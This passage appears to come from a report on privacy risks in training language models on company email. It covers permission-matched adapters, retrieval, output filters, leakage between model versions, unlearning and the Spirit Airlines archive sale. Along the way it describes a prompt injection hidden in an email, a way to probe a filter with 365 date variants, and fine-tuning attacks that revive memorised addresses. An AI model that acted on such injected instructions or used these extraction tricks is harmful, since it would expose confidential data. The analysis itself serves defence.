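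To test whether a system keeps groups' text separate, an auditor logs in as someone with access to one group's text and asks questions about it, then asks the same questions as someone without access. The difference in accuracy is the *utility gap*. Jayaraman and colleagues measured it on public collections of questions and news stories, assigning different subjects to different groups. The table gives the gap in percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B when the user had access to two groups.

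| Collection | Both adapters running | Adapters merged | One adapter trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 20 | 18 | 59 |
| WMDP (hazardous science and security) | 27 | 21 | 34 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 9 | 5 | 31 |
| RCV1 (news stories) | 3 | 4 | 24 |

The gap is small after merging because merging damaged what the adapters had learned about their own subjects, so authorised users lost much of the benefit of training. The small gap doesn't mean that forbidden text leaked, since the merged adapter contains only weights that the user may query.

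In their other test, membership inference, the auditor checks whether the model's probabilities reveal which group's text shaped the adapter in use. A high score is good here. With one adapter running, the AUC was between 0.93 and 1.00 on these four collections, depending on the method. On a fifth, PubMedQA, the researchers had created the groups by clustering similar medical questions. The accuracy gap was close to zero, but the best membership inference method still told the groups apart almost perfectly. A firm whose departments write about the same things would therefore learn little from comparing accuracy.

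Both tests can catch a setup mistake, such as software that loads the wrong adapter. Unlike a test with planted canaries, neither checks for a particular secret.

The experiments used neatly separated subjects rather than email, where different messages have overlapping audiences. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their system struggles with more than a handful of groups and doesn't handle deep hierarchies of groups with arbitrary overlaps.

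### Why merging loses quality

Suppose the finance adapter raises a certain weight by 0.4 and the legal adapter lowers it by 0.2. Their average raises it by 0.1, which is wrong for both. If such clashes were the main problem, a merging method that accounted better for the direction of each adapter's changes should help.

*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and found no advantage over plain averaging. When two groups were merged, Llama answered 0.53 per cent of the SimpleQA questions correctly with either method. The researchers suggest that the adapters interfere with each other in later processing, in a way that comparing their weights doesn't reveal.

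However, accuracy that close to zero makes it hard to detect whether a method is better. The paper also gives two figures for the benefit of a single SimpleQA adapter that are hard to reconcile: 1.1 percentage points on average in one comparison, and 11.8 for three of the ten subjects in another. The result is a reason not to rely on clever merging, but it doesn't establish why merging fails.

Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.65 for single adapters and concluded that modular adapters do not guarantee privacy. Jayaraman and colleagues would interpret a higher score on the same test as better access control. The two interpretations concern different people. Someone allowed to read the finance department's mail learns nothing improper by detecting that mail in the finance adapter, but an outsider who obtained the adapter could learn a good deal.

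*AdapterSwap* (2024) trained adapters on different categories of web text and had the system complete documents with and without access to the relevant adapter. Mistral's perplexity was 1.9 with access and 28.2 without. A perplexity of 1.9 means the model gave the correct token an average probability of about 53 per cent, which suggests that the adapter had memorised much of the text. The firm should protect an adapter as carefully as the mailboxes it was trained on.

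### Combining models without merging weights

Tiwari and colleagues train a separate adapter for each group, which avoids training for every combination of groups. For each question, their system picks the few adapters that seem most relevant from those the user may query and combines them, for example by averaging their predictions. If the finance adapter gives a word a 60 per cent probability of coming next and the legal adapter gives it 20 per cent, the combined probability is 40 per cent.

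The step that picks the modules can itself leak confidential information. If the firm trained this selector on the whole archive, it might learn from the Fenbrook thread to send questions about the site to the redundancy-law module. An employee with access to that module could then guess something about the plan from the choice of module. Tiwari and colleagues therefore designed selectors that use only information the current user may access.

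Tiwari and colleagues tested the system on Reddit posts, grouped by forum, and on code, grouped by repository. Compared with models trained only on public text, perplexity improved by 38 per cent on the posts and by 44 to 62 per cent on the code. The system added at most 1.9 per cent to the response time if the modules ran in parallel. But each Reddit group had between 3,000 and 900,000 pieces of text, far more than a typical email thread. For very large numbers of small groups, they suggest that differential privacy may be more practical.

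*DOMBA* instead offers one service to everyone. It trains two models on text from different access levels and combines their predictions with an average that stays close to the lower value, such as the harmonic mean. Suppose only one model was trained on the Fenbrook thread, and it gives the closing date a probability of 90 per cent while the other gives it 0.1 per cent. An ordinary average would be about 45 per cent, but the harmonic mean is 0.2 per cent. The method fails if both models learned the date, for example because the head of finance's note was in the other model's training data. It also hides the date from the eight people who are allowed to know it.

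LOCKET, a system described in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026), uses a secret key to choose between two adapters. One is trained on the original text and the other on a protected version, such as text with the personal details masked. A small trained program, the *router*, reads the key at the start of the request and selects the original adapter if the key is valid. Text typed after the key cannot affect the choice, because the router receives only the key and the marker before it. In tests with models of 1 to 8 billion weights, on data that included the Enron email, the router always chose correctly. The firm can cancel a stolen key by replacing it and briefly retraining the router, without changing the adapters.

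However, people without a key still query the default adapter, which was trained on messages they may not read. Masking removes the names from the Fenbrook thread but leaves the closure plan, so the adapter was still trained on the plan. LOCKET keeps the access rule only if the firm trains the default adapter on text that everyone may read. Ordinary log-in software could then select the adapter without a trained router.

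*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers a single shared model's internal signals according to the user's permissions, without changing the model's weights. The paper argues that privileged knowledge is nearly impossible to separate cleanly from general ability inside a model. If so, that is also a reason never to train the shared model on restricted text, since steering has to work on every question.

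### Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning

Companies can already buy a version of access-matched training. According to Bhatt and colleagues, Microsoft's Copilot Tuning uses an early form of their method for choosing documents and users. A customer selects files and names the groups that will use the tuned *agent*, an assistant for a particular task. The software leaves out any file those groups can't open and suggests other groups that would let it include more files.

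The product works mainly with shared files, where groups are easier to define than in email. Microsoft also requires at least 5,000 Copilot licences, so small firms such as the Fenbrook one would not qualify. These details come from preview documentation written before a wider release planned for April 2026, and Microsoft may have changed them since.

Permissions become a problem after training. Microsoft's system copies the selected files and records who could open them at the time. It doesn't update the copy when the originals change, and the firm's data loss prevention and retention policies don't apply to the copy. The system keeps the copy while the agent is active, for up to two years.

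Suppose the Fenbrook firm were large enough to tune an agent, and did so for its finance department. A month later, it restricts one of the training files to three directors. The rest of the department can no longer open the file, but they can still use the agent trained on it. Microsoft advises customers to treat each model as a copy of its training data. This is sound advice, and it implies that the firm should withdraw or retrain the agent.

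An employee who leaves the department is a simpler case. If the firm shared the agent with the finance group, removing her from the group should end her access. If the firm shared the agent with her by name, somebody has to remember to remove her access to it separately.

The agent's owner can also change who may use it at any time. Microsoft's guide does not describe any step that checks new users against the training files' permissions, so a well-meaning owner might share the agent with people who were never allowed to open some of those files. In its product overview, Microsoft promises that tuned agents return only information that users are authorised to access. That is a safe description on the day of training, but whether it stays true depends on the customer.

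The administrator's guide is also inconsistent about whether turning off tuning for the whole company stops people using existing agents. An administrator who discovers a leak should block or delete the agent itself, which works regardless of the company-wide setting. Bhatt and colleagues leave permissions that change, or that were wrong from the start, to future work.

### Retrieval with a check at each question

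With retrieval, the firm doesn't have to decide in advance who will share a model. When the technician asks about the future of the site, the software searches only the messages her account is allowed to open. If she joins or leaves a project, her access to its messages changes by her next question, provided the software reads current permissions and not an old copy.

When an answer is meant for someone else, checking only the asker's permissions isn't enough. Bhatt and colleagues propose that every recipient must have permission to read a passage before the model receives it. This rule would have kept the closing date out of the head of finance's note about summer holidays, because the Fenbrook staff aren't allowed to read the thread containing it. It would also block an attack in which an outsider hides instructions in an email telling the assistant to look up confidential material and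 include it in the reply.

The stricter rule makes the assistant less useful. Customers are allowed to read hardly any of the firm's internal files, so an assistant could use hardly any of them when replying to a customer. Bhatt and colleagues allow an exception if the user sees the passage and agrees to share it, but people who approve dozens of drafts a day may stop checking them closely.

Retrieval also exposes files whose permissions are too broad. A pay spreadsheet in a folder open to all staff may have been safe for years because nobody knew it was there, but an assistant can find it in seconds. This is the most likely explanation for the reported cases in which Copilot users found personnel files and the chief executive's email. Training on the folder would be no safer, since the spreadsheet would count as readable by everyone. The firm could quickly correct the folder's permissions,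 but that wouldn't change the weights of a model already trained on it.

| Situation | Adapter trained for a group | Retrieval with current permissions |
|---|---|---|
| An employee loses access | Ends when the firm changes who may use the adapter | Ends at the next question |
| The firm restricts a document | The adapter keeps what it learned | The document drops out of the next search |
| A user asks where an answer came from | No direct link to a message | The system can show the passage |
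| A folder is open to too many people | Correcting the folder doesn't correct the adapter | The leak stops when the firm corrects the folder |
| The task needs the firm's writing style | Learns from the whole training set | Sees only the passages it retrieves |

Microsoft has advised customers to use retrieval for broad questions and information that changes daily, and to fine-tune for repetitive tasks that need a particular style. Tiwari and colleagues say that general models often make poor use of retrieved passages until they are fine-tuned to use them. A firm can combine the two by fine-tuning a model on text that all staff may read, so that it learns the house style, and retrieving everything else under the user's own permissions.

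### What leaks from a retrieval system

Without permission checks, retrieval can leak as much as training. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, compared the two on the Enron emails using GPT-2. Their system stored each word in the emails with the text before it. To predict a word, it found the stored text most similar to the current text and blended the words that had followed it with GPT-2's prediction.

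The researchers then tried to extract phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses, and separately to reconstruct longer passages. They counted a passage as reconstructed if it overlapped substantially with a real email.

| System | Perplexity | Contact details and web addresses recovered | Passages reconstructed, out of 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on Enron | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
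| GPT-2 with the Enron store | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 with the Enron store | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

The retrieval store leaked seven more contact details than fine-tuning did but 29 fewer passages, so these figures only partly support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the store was the greater risk. The system that combined the two leaked the most on both measures. A firm that adds retrieval to a fine-tuned model therefore has two sources of leaks to control.

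Replacing the contact details in both the store and the fine-tuning text cut the number recovered from 54 to zero. Perplexity rose only slightly, to between 16.38 and 16.83. As in other scrubbing experiments, the test covered only details that software could recognise.

The experiment is old, and current products differ from it in two ways. Today's systems usually give the model whole passages, which makes word-for-word repetition easier. But Huang and colleagues assumed that anyone could query the entire store, whereas a workplace system can refuse to search messages the user isn't allowed to open. If the head of finance asks about the Fenbrook thread, which she can already open, and the assistant quotes it exactly, it has disclosed nothing new to her. Exact quotation becomes a leak when the permissions are wrong or the answer goes to another reader.

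### Output filters

A firm that has already trained one model on everyone's mail could use a filter to compare each answer with the restricted messages and block close matches before staff see them. The filter would catch "Fenbrook will close on 30 June" but probably miss a paraphrase such as "the northern site won't be needed after the first half of the year". Bhatt and colleagues argue that filters also miss disguised information, such as a confidential figure that appears as the date of a meeting, but they don't measure how often this happens.

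A stricter filter could use another language model to compare meanings. It would need access to every restricted message and a list of who may read each one. It would also block some harmless answers.

Blocking an answer can confirm a secret. The technician could ask the assistant to repeat a sentence about the closure 365 times, with a different date each time. If the filter blocks only the sentence with 30 June, she learns that this is the closure date.

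Telling the model to enforce the access rules itself is no more dependable. Jayaraman and colleagues put the rules in the prompt and found this ineffective. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a test on invented organisations in which GPT-4.1 had difficulty applying several interacting rules. Newer models may follow such rules better, but the firm would still depend on the model making the right decision every time.

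Filters are more useful for card numbers and other strings with a fixed format.

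## Retraining the model and deleting messages from it

A leak test covers only the version of the model tested. Firms replace their models regularly, because staff take on new projects and better base models come out. Some updates add messages to the training data, and others remove them, for example after an employee leaves. Either change can let someone extract text that nobody could extract from the previous version.

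### Comparing two versions of a model

Someone who can query both the old and the new version can look for sentences that the new one predicts much better. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, an early study from Microsoft, measured this with a *differential score*. For each token in a sentence, they subtracted the old model's probability from the new model's, then added up the differences:

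score = Σ [Pr_new(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) − Pr_old(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)]

Suppose the Fenbrook firm trained one model in January, before the closure thread existed, and another in April. In the sentence "Fenbrook will close on 30 June", the January model gives "close", "30" and "June" probabilities of 2, 1 and 10 per cent. The April model gives them 42, 61 and 95 per cent. The increases add 0.40 + 0.60 + 0.85 = 1.85 to the sentence's score, while "Thank you very much" scores close to zero because both models predict it equally well. A search program can build the highest-scoring sentences one word at a time, so the technician doesn't need to suspect a closure beforehand.

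In one test, the researchers trained a model on Reddit comments, then trained a new one on the same comments plus messages from a newsgroup about the Middle East. When they compared the two models to search for phrases starting with "Turkey", "Turkey searched an American plane" ranked second. The phrase appeared six times in the added messages and never in the Reddit comments. A similar search using only the new model did not rank it in the top 10,000.

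Adding harmless text to the same update did little to hide the sensitive part. A planted five-word phrase scored about 3.04 out of 5 whether the update contained no other new text or as much new text as old. Training the model further on other text afterwards worked much better, cutting the score from 3.27 to 0.26. Showing users only the few most likely next words also reduced leakage.

Comparing the old and new models can also reveal deletions, because a sentence that the old model predicts much better is probably one that the firm removed. A deletion can therefore draw attention to the messages it was meant to protect. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that old versions may survive on users' devices or in other people's copies. Their models were small and chose whole words from small vocabularies, so the exact results may not carry over to current models. The firm should still withdraw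 every copy of the old version and avoid exposing either model's probabilities, since these precautions take little effort.

### Details that return after later training

Memorised text usually becomes harder to extract as the model trains on other material, but it can become easier to extract again even when the later material doesn't repeat it.

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text in which they had inserted Enron email addresses, each only once. At regular points during training, they gave the model 25,000 short prompts taken from the web and searched its output for the addresses. The model did not produce some addresses soon after training on them, but did produce them at a later check. This *assisted memorisation* accounted for up to a third of the memorised addresses. It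 also occurred in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B.

Later training text containing similar names seemed to make email addresses from earlier text extractable. The researchers identified 177 such addresses, removed text that contained the names in them, and repeated that stretch of training. Afterwards, 167 of the addresses (94 per cent) no longer appeared. Some would probably have disappeared anyway, since in a separate test of four addresses, training on fresh text made them extractable in only about 36 per cent of trials. But the fall was larger than chance alone would suggest. At a company, training on a new employee's mail could therefore expose the address of a former colleague with a similar name.

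Someone can also revive details on purpose. In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023) assumed that an attacker already knows a few genuine pairs of names and email addresses from a model's training data. The attacker fine-tunes the model on those pairs, then asks for other people's addresses in the same format. With GPT-2, this recovered up to 35.19 per cent of the Enron addresses. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning on ten examples through OpenAI's service recovered nearly 70 per cent of the addresses tested, for less than $20.

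Chen and colleagues compared the model's internal signals before and after it had seemingly forgotten the pairs of names and email addresses. The signals linking them had largely survived in every layer except the last, and fine-tuning on a few pairs helped rebuild them there. However, some of the recovered addresses may be guesses based on a company's naming pattern. For social security numbers, which nobody can work out from a name, the highest recovery rate was 2.08 per cent.

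*Sleeping Secrets* describes a version of the attack that needs no genuine pairs of names and addresses. The researchers trained models on 3,000 names and addresses, then on Wikipedia text until they gave fewer correct answers. They had each model guess people's addresses, kept the 50 guesses it rated most likely, and trained an adapter on them without checking whether any were right. Across six models with up to 4 billion weights, the number of correct addresses rose by 6 to 21 out of 100.

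The table gives the result for GPT-2 Medium, followed by three controls.

| Test | Correct out of 100, before the adapter | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model had trained on the 100 addresses | 42 | 63 |
| Same model, adapter trained only on guesses for unrelated people | 42 | 57.3 |
| Model had never trained on the 100 addresses | 13 | 13 |
| Addresses replaced with random strings | 1 | 1 |

A model that had never trained on the 100 addresses could guess 13 of them, and the adapters did not raise that number. Better guessing therefore can't explain the rise from 42 to 63. In the second row, none of the guesses used to train the adapters matched a correct answer, so the adapters could not have taught the model the addresses again.

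This method does not revive everything. The model originally produced 95 of the 100 random strings but only 1 after training on other text, and the adapter brought none back. *Sleeping Secrets* attributes the difference between addresses and random strings to how training changes the weights. An update that improves answers about one person can improve answers about others if their names and addresses are linked in similar ways. The link between "Fenbrook" and "30 June" has no such similarity to others, which is mildly reassuring for business secrets. But a closing date has only 365 possible values, far fewer than a random 12-character string, so even a faint remaining trace might help someone find it.

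Training on harmless facts can have a similar effect. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model answers questions and a program rewards correct answers. Their 1,052 questions covered obscure facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, and contained no email addresses. They then tested three models on 200 Enron addresses from the models' general training data, allowing ten attempts at each. Separately, they asked the models to list Enron addresses.

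| Model | Addresses recovered by name, before | After | Real addresses listed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% | 13.5% | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) | 15.5% | 37.0% | 50 | 83 |

To limit guessing, Zhang and Mireshghallah excluded every address that followed one of six common patterns, such as first name and surname separated by a dot. The models produced none of the 100 invented addresses used as a control. The share of DeepSeek's listed addresses that were genuine was 82 per cent both before and after training, so the model wasn't just inventing more addresses. Zhang and Mireshghallah conclude that the training gave the models better access to facts they had already stored.

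The evidence is strong but has gaps. The invented addresses combined fragments of names with numbers, which makes them harder to guess than a real address based on a nickname. The table uses the best-performing saved version of each model, which probably exaggerates the increase somewhat. The addresses came from general training, so the result applies most directly to companies whose archives are used to train a developer's base model. No one has yet shown the same effect for messages that a firm used in its own fine-tuning.

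A company that tested only the model's general ability and willingness to refuse could easily miss this change. DeepSeek refused 8.78 per cent of requests for an address both before and after training, and Qwen3-8B's scores on a short general-knowledge test stayed about the same. To detect the change, the company has to repeat the leak test, including for messages it used in earlier rounds of training.

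### Ways to delete messages

A firm may need to delete messages because an employee has left, a client has withdrawn or a retention period has ended. It has to find every copy before changing the model. If the Fenbrook firm's head of operations leaves and the firm deletes only that person's mailbox, seven copies of the closure thread remain. Deleting everything before a cut-off date can also miss copies, because a recent reply can quote a message that should have expired years ago.

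The firm then has several ways to remove the messages' influence from the model.

| Method | Effect on the model | Main cost | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from the base model | Removes all influence of the deleted messages | A complete training run | Missed copies and old versions of the model |
| Drop an adapter | Removes everything the adapter learned | Loses what it learned from other messages too | Anything the base model had memorised |
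| Approximate unlearning | Makes chosen outputs less likely | Some loss of quality | Possibly the stored information itself |

Borkar and colleagues call retraining without the deleted data the "current gold standard". The firm must start again from the base model, because continuing from last year's fine-tuned version would keep the influence of messages it has since deleted. If the firm trains only an adapter, this is much less work than training a whole model. The firm can also handle several deletion requests in one run, but the deleted messages stay in the current model until then.

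Deleting an adapter is quick and exact because LoRA never changes the base model's weights. This suits a firm that keeps a separate adapter for each client or project, since it can delete the relevant adapter if a client withdraws. It works poorly for a departing employee, whose messages are mixed with everyone else's in a shared adapter. It also fails if the firm has merged the adapter into the model it uses and hasn't kept the original base model.

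A firm can reduce the retraining that a deletion requires by dividing its archive into parts, or *shards*, and training a separate model on each. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues describe this approach, in which the firm retrains only the models whose shards contained the deleted text. But it is difficult to divide email so that each deletion affects only a few shards. If the firm groups messages by mailbox, the Fenbrook thread could be in eight shards. If it keeps each thread together, one employee's correspondence could be spread across all the shards.

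*Approximate unlearning* changes the finished model's weights to make particular outputs less likely. The firm doesn't have to repeat the original training, but it needs to specify what the model should forget. It may therefore have to keep a copy of the deleted material until it has tested the result.

### How deleting one person's details exposes another's

Even full retraining can expose people whose data the original model had not leaked. Borkar (2023), in *What can we learn from Data Leakage and Unlearning for Law?*, inserted 6,523 Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on it and extracted 44 of them. After he removed those 44 from the text and trained again, the new model output 20 addresses that had not appeared before, though the total fell by more than half.

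That experiment picked tokens partly at random, so some of the 20 might have appeared by chance. Borkar and colleagues later tested the effect more carefully with GPT-2 XL, using greedy decoding and the same 25,000 prompts each time. They removed every address they could extract, fine-tuned the base model again and repeated the test. The first retrained model revealed a new set of addresses. They found no more after four rounds, though different prompts might still have revealed some.

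To account for random differences between training runs, the researchers trained five more models on the original text. In every comparison, the models trained after a deletion revealed more unique addresses than these five did. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones, so the effect doesn't depend on choosing the people most at risk for deletion.

The newly exposed addresses already had low perplexity in the first model, close to that of the addresses it revealed, so they were apparently close to being extractable from the start. Greedy decoding gives only one answer to each prompt, so removing the answer that used to come first may allow the next one to appear. Sampling many answers from the original model might have revealed some of these addresses already. The deletion may therefore have done more to change which addresses a particular test revealed than to increase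 the total risk. Still, a firm that checks only whether the deleted person's details have disappeared would miss the newly exposed addresses of other people.

Adding people to the training data can have the same kind of effect. When Borkar and colleagues added more addresses to the training text, they could extract more of the addresses that were already there. With random sampling, they extracted 57 addresses from a model trained on half the collection and 283 from one trained on all of it. Extraction of the addresses in the smallest training set rose more than sevenfold.

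### Szep and colleagues' comparison of defences

Szep and colleagues compared four ways to reduce the leakage of names from fine-tuned models:

- *Differential privacy* adds noise and clips gradients during fine-tuning.
- *Regularisation* alternates ordinary training steps with steps that discourage the model from predicting names.
- *Unlearning* comes after fine-tuning. Their method, UnDial, lowers the model's own scores for selected names and trains it to match the altered predictions.
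- *Preference alignment* also comes after fine-tuning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), gives the model pairs of passages, one with the original names and one with them masked, and trains it to favour the masked version.

The next table covers the models trained on German hospital discharge summaries. The task score measures how closely a model's follow-up plans matched the doctors' in meaning, with a maximum of 1. "Correct names" counts how often the model produced the correct name when the testers supplied the preceding text and the name's first letter. "Any patient or doctor" counts outputs that named anyone in the collection when the testers supplied only the preceding text. The figures for the 1-billion-weight model are averages over three to five runs, while those for the 8-billion-weight model come from one run.

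| Training | Task score, 1B | Correct names, 1B | Any patient or doctor, 1B | Task score, 8B | Correct names, 8B | Any patient or doctor, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.719 | 45.6 | 1,562 | 0.739 | 48 | 5,469 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 6 | 0.701 | 27.3 | 327 | 0.715 | 50 | 1,177 |
| Unlearning | 0.700 | 29.0 | 1,631 | 0.635 | 51 | 1,195 |
| Preference alignment | 0.721 | 31.0 | 1,343 | 0.701 | 3 | 18 |

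Differential privacy reduced leakage the most on the smaller model, with a small loss of quality. On the larger model, preference alignment almost eliminated leakage, while differential privacy and unlearning left the number of correct names roughly unchanged. Regularisation made leakage worse in the one run on the smaller model, where the number of correct names rose from 91 to 6,841 and the task score fell from 0.715 to 0.677. Szep and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between regularisation's two training goals.

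They note that even the best method for the smaller model cut the number of correct names by only about 40 per cent. But the base model produced 25 correct names before fine-tuning, and the three methods in the table brought the average down to between 27 and 31, so these methods removed most of the increase that fine-tuning caused.

Szep and colleagues conclude that methods applied after fine-tuning balance privacy and quality more consistently. They found these methods faster and less sensitive to training settings, whereas differential privacy often needed larger batches and longer training. The methods applied after fine-tuning also did better when the testers drew 32 random answers to each prompt. From the smaller model, the testers recovered 71 correct names after ordinary training, 91 with differential privacy, 43 with unlearning and 42 with preference alignment.

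The repeated runs don't fully support this conclusion. On the smaller model, the number of outputs naming anyone in the collection varied far less between runs with differential privacy than with either post-training method, and the paper itself calls differential privacy the most stable approach for that model. The case for post-training methods also depends heavily on preference alignment in a single run of the larger model, where unlearning lowered task quality by 10 points and did not reduce the number of correct names.

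On the synthetic financial documents, preference alignment cut the number of recovered names from 3,601 to 2,616, but accuracy fell from 87 to 79 per cent. For unlearning, the paper's main results give 2,717 names and its appendix gives 4,031, so it is unclear whether the method helped. On the discharge summaries, random sampling recovered 107 names from a model trained with both differential privacy and preference alignment, more than from a model trained with either method alone.

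The names used for unlearning in these experiments also did not overlap with those in the leak test. The results therefore show whether a model became less likely to reveal names in general, but not how well unlearning would remove one departing employee's details after a deletion request.

### Whether unlearning erases or suppresses

A model that no longer gives an answer may have lost the information or only become less likely to produce it. Preference alignment, for example, trains a model to favour text with names masked, and the model could learn to do this while still storing the names.

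Szep and colleagues tried to draw out more names with different prompts. One prompt, which presented the request as a data recovery task, raised the number of outputs naming anyone in the collection from 1,163 to 45,124 in a model trained with preference alignment. The base model, which had never trained on the records, produced 45,637 with the same prompt, so most of the matches were probably common names that happened to be in the collection. The test doesn't settle whether the fine-tuned model still held suppressed details about the patients.

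*Sleeping Secrets* tested revival after unlearning more directly, using negative preference optimisation, which trains a model against the answers it should forget. After a moderate amount of unlearning, GPT-2 Medium still gave 71 of the 100 addresses, and the reviving adapter raised this only to 71.3. After stronger unlearning, it gave 32 with or without the adapter. In contrast, the same attack added 21 addresses to the model that had only been trained on other text.

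This suggests that targeted unlearning resists revival better than ordinary forgetting. It doesn't show that the information was gone, because 32 correct addresses is well above the 13 a model could guess without training on them. The experiment covered one small model and one unlearning method, and it did not include an attempt to revive the addresses with genuine pairs, which had worked better on the other models. *Sleeping Secrets* also cites earlier work in which fine-tuning after unlearning brought back the targeted information.

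A firm that relies on unlearning should therefore test the model again after further training. It can fine-tune a copy on harmless examples in the same format as the deleted details, then repeat the leak test. If the details return, the unlearning only suppressed them. If they don't, a different kind of training might still bring them back, so the firm would have to repeat the test after later updates.

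Retraining from the base model gives much stronger assurance that a deleted message is gone, because a new model can't retain a message it wasn't trained on. For material with a known deletion date, such as a client's case files, the simplest option is to leave it out of training and use retrieval instead. The firm can then delete the files, the search index and any stored copies without changing the model.

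## Message archives sold to AI developers, and the law

A firm that trains its own model can later retrain it or take it out of use. If the firm instead sells its messages to an AI developer, only the developer can do either. The seller is often a company about to close. Google's purchase of Spirit Airlines' archive is the first known very large sale. The sale went through a bankruptcy court, so many of its terms are public.

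### The Spirit Airlines sale

Spirit, a US budget airline, sought bankruptcy protection in August 2025 and stopped flying on 2 May 2026. On 14 August it auctioned its internal data. PPC Land, an advertising news site that examined the court filings, reported that Google won with a bid of $10 million. Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI developers, made the backup bid of $7.5 million. Spirit filed notice of the result at 10 p.m. that Friday, and objections were due by 4 p.m. on Monday.

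| Part of the archive | Amount listed in August |
|---|---|
| Emails since 2018, from 80,000 accounts | 100 million |
| Microsoft Teams records | 500 million |
| OneDrive and SharePoint items | 37.7 million |
| IT support tickets | 667,563 |
| Payroll records | 3.4 million |
| Employees with personnel records, since 1986 | 175,658 |

The list also included legal memos, litigation files, board presentations and papers on possible mergers. It left out customer profiles, loyalty accounts and recordings of customer calls. The amounts may be too low because, according to SmarterArticles, the November filing that listed 1.9 billion emails also listed 664 million Teams records.

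Spirit's answer to privacy concerns was *de-identification*, which means processing data, for example by scrubbing it, so that it no longer points to particular people. A contractor would process the files before Google received them and certify that they met California's legal standard for de-identified data and a federal standard for health information. Google would pay for the work and could comment on how the contractor did it.

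The contractor also had to preserve "referential integrity", meaning the links between records. If a mechanic wrote an email, opened a support ticket and appeared in a training record, the processed data would still show that all three involved the same person. Those links make the archive more useful for training AI models but also make it easier to identify the mechanic.

The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA objected in a filing, quoted in *‘Adding insult to injury’* (Hong, 2026), that the deal's privacy protections were designed for customers, even though a disproportionate share of the data concerned employees. The union wanted protection for the contents of staff records but didn't ask the court to undo the auction. According to the aviation news service ch-aviation, it also argued that the preserved links could let someone reconstruct information about individuals or small groups.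 Google replied that it would receive no personal information. The court postponed the hearing planned for 19 August.

A court-appointed consumer privacy ombudsman recommended approving the sale, saying that proposed changes dealt with the risks to Spirit's 97 million customers. EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026) notes that her review did not assess risks to employees or third parties. This is probably because US bankruptcy law provides for an ombudsman when a company sells certain personal information, which it defines as details people gave the company to obtain something for personal or household use. That definition covers a passenger's booking but not a flight attendant's email to her manager.

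The union therefore did much of the work of representing employees, with support from 121 members of Congress who criticised the sale. Google accepted new terms on 9 November. Besides the medical, drug-test and disciplinary records already mentioned, the exclusions cover performance reviews, payroll information, and grievance and arbitration filings, according to *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data* (Vasile, 2026). The sale would still give Google most of the corporate information it wanted.

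The new terms also added an independent assessor, whom the union helps choose. The contractor must estimate the risk that someone could identify passengers or employees from the processed records. It can't certify the data until the assessor has examined that estimate (Airways Magazine, *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*). Google must keep the data confidential and may not knowingly try to identify anyone in it.

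Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November. Smalley quotes a court filing in which Lane found that the procedures for preparing the data complied with data protection law. The union's withdrawal of its objection depended on a written order matching the agreed terms. EconoTimes reported on 18 November that the court had not yet entered that order and that nobody had confirmed the transfer.

### What the agreed terms leave open

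The terms mainly protect people who could be identified. They are much stronger than the August version because an outsider checks the contractor's work before the data is transferred. But the contractor will have to rely almost entirely on software, because a person spending ten seconds on each of 600 million emails and Teams records would need about 830 working years.

Software used on that scale will miss some names. In the Enron test, 13 taggers working together still left a name in 1.6 per cent of the messages. At that rate, 1.6 million out of 100 million emails would still contain a name. Spirit's contractor may do better, but the assessor can't check every message and is examining an estimate of the risk.

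The agreement protects business content much less. Suppose the Fenbrook firm failed and sold its archive on the same terms. The contractor would remove Dana Whitlock's name and the note about her sick leave, but the closing date, the severance budget and the lawyer's advice could stay because they identify nobody. The closing date might no longer matter by then, but a supplier's secret discount or a customer's plans for a new product could still be worth a lot to a competitor.

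People outside the company are in a weak position too. Suppliers, job applicants and employees' relatives appear in the messages. De-identification should remove their names, but the ombudsman didn't assess the risks to them, and they had no union to negotiate for them. Most probably don't know that the archive mentions them.

Another gap is that the August agreement allowed Google to pass the processed data to others who accepted the same restrictions, with no limit on how many times this could happen and no duty to disclose who received it. The duty of confidentiality agreed in November may restrict this. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that whenever someone copies, licenses or steals such a dataset, somebody finds a way to connect the data points. Bhatnagar has a commercial interest in this concern, but the AgentDoxx experiment supports it, since most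 of the selected speakers were still identifiable after their names were masked.

The privacy lawyer Alan Chapell pointed out, in a post quoted by PPC Land, that Google has opposed sharing search data with rivals on the grounds that truly anonymising it is nearly impossible. The links preserved in Spirit's records create a similar difficulty, though a person's search history may be more distinctive than a maintenance request. In both disputes, Google's position on anonymisation suits its commercial interests.

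### Who buys workplace data and why

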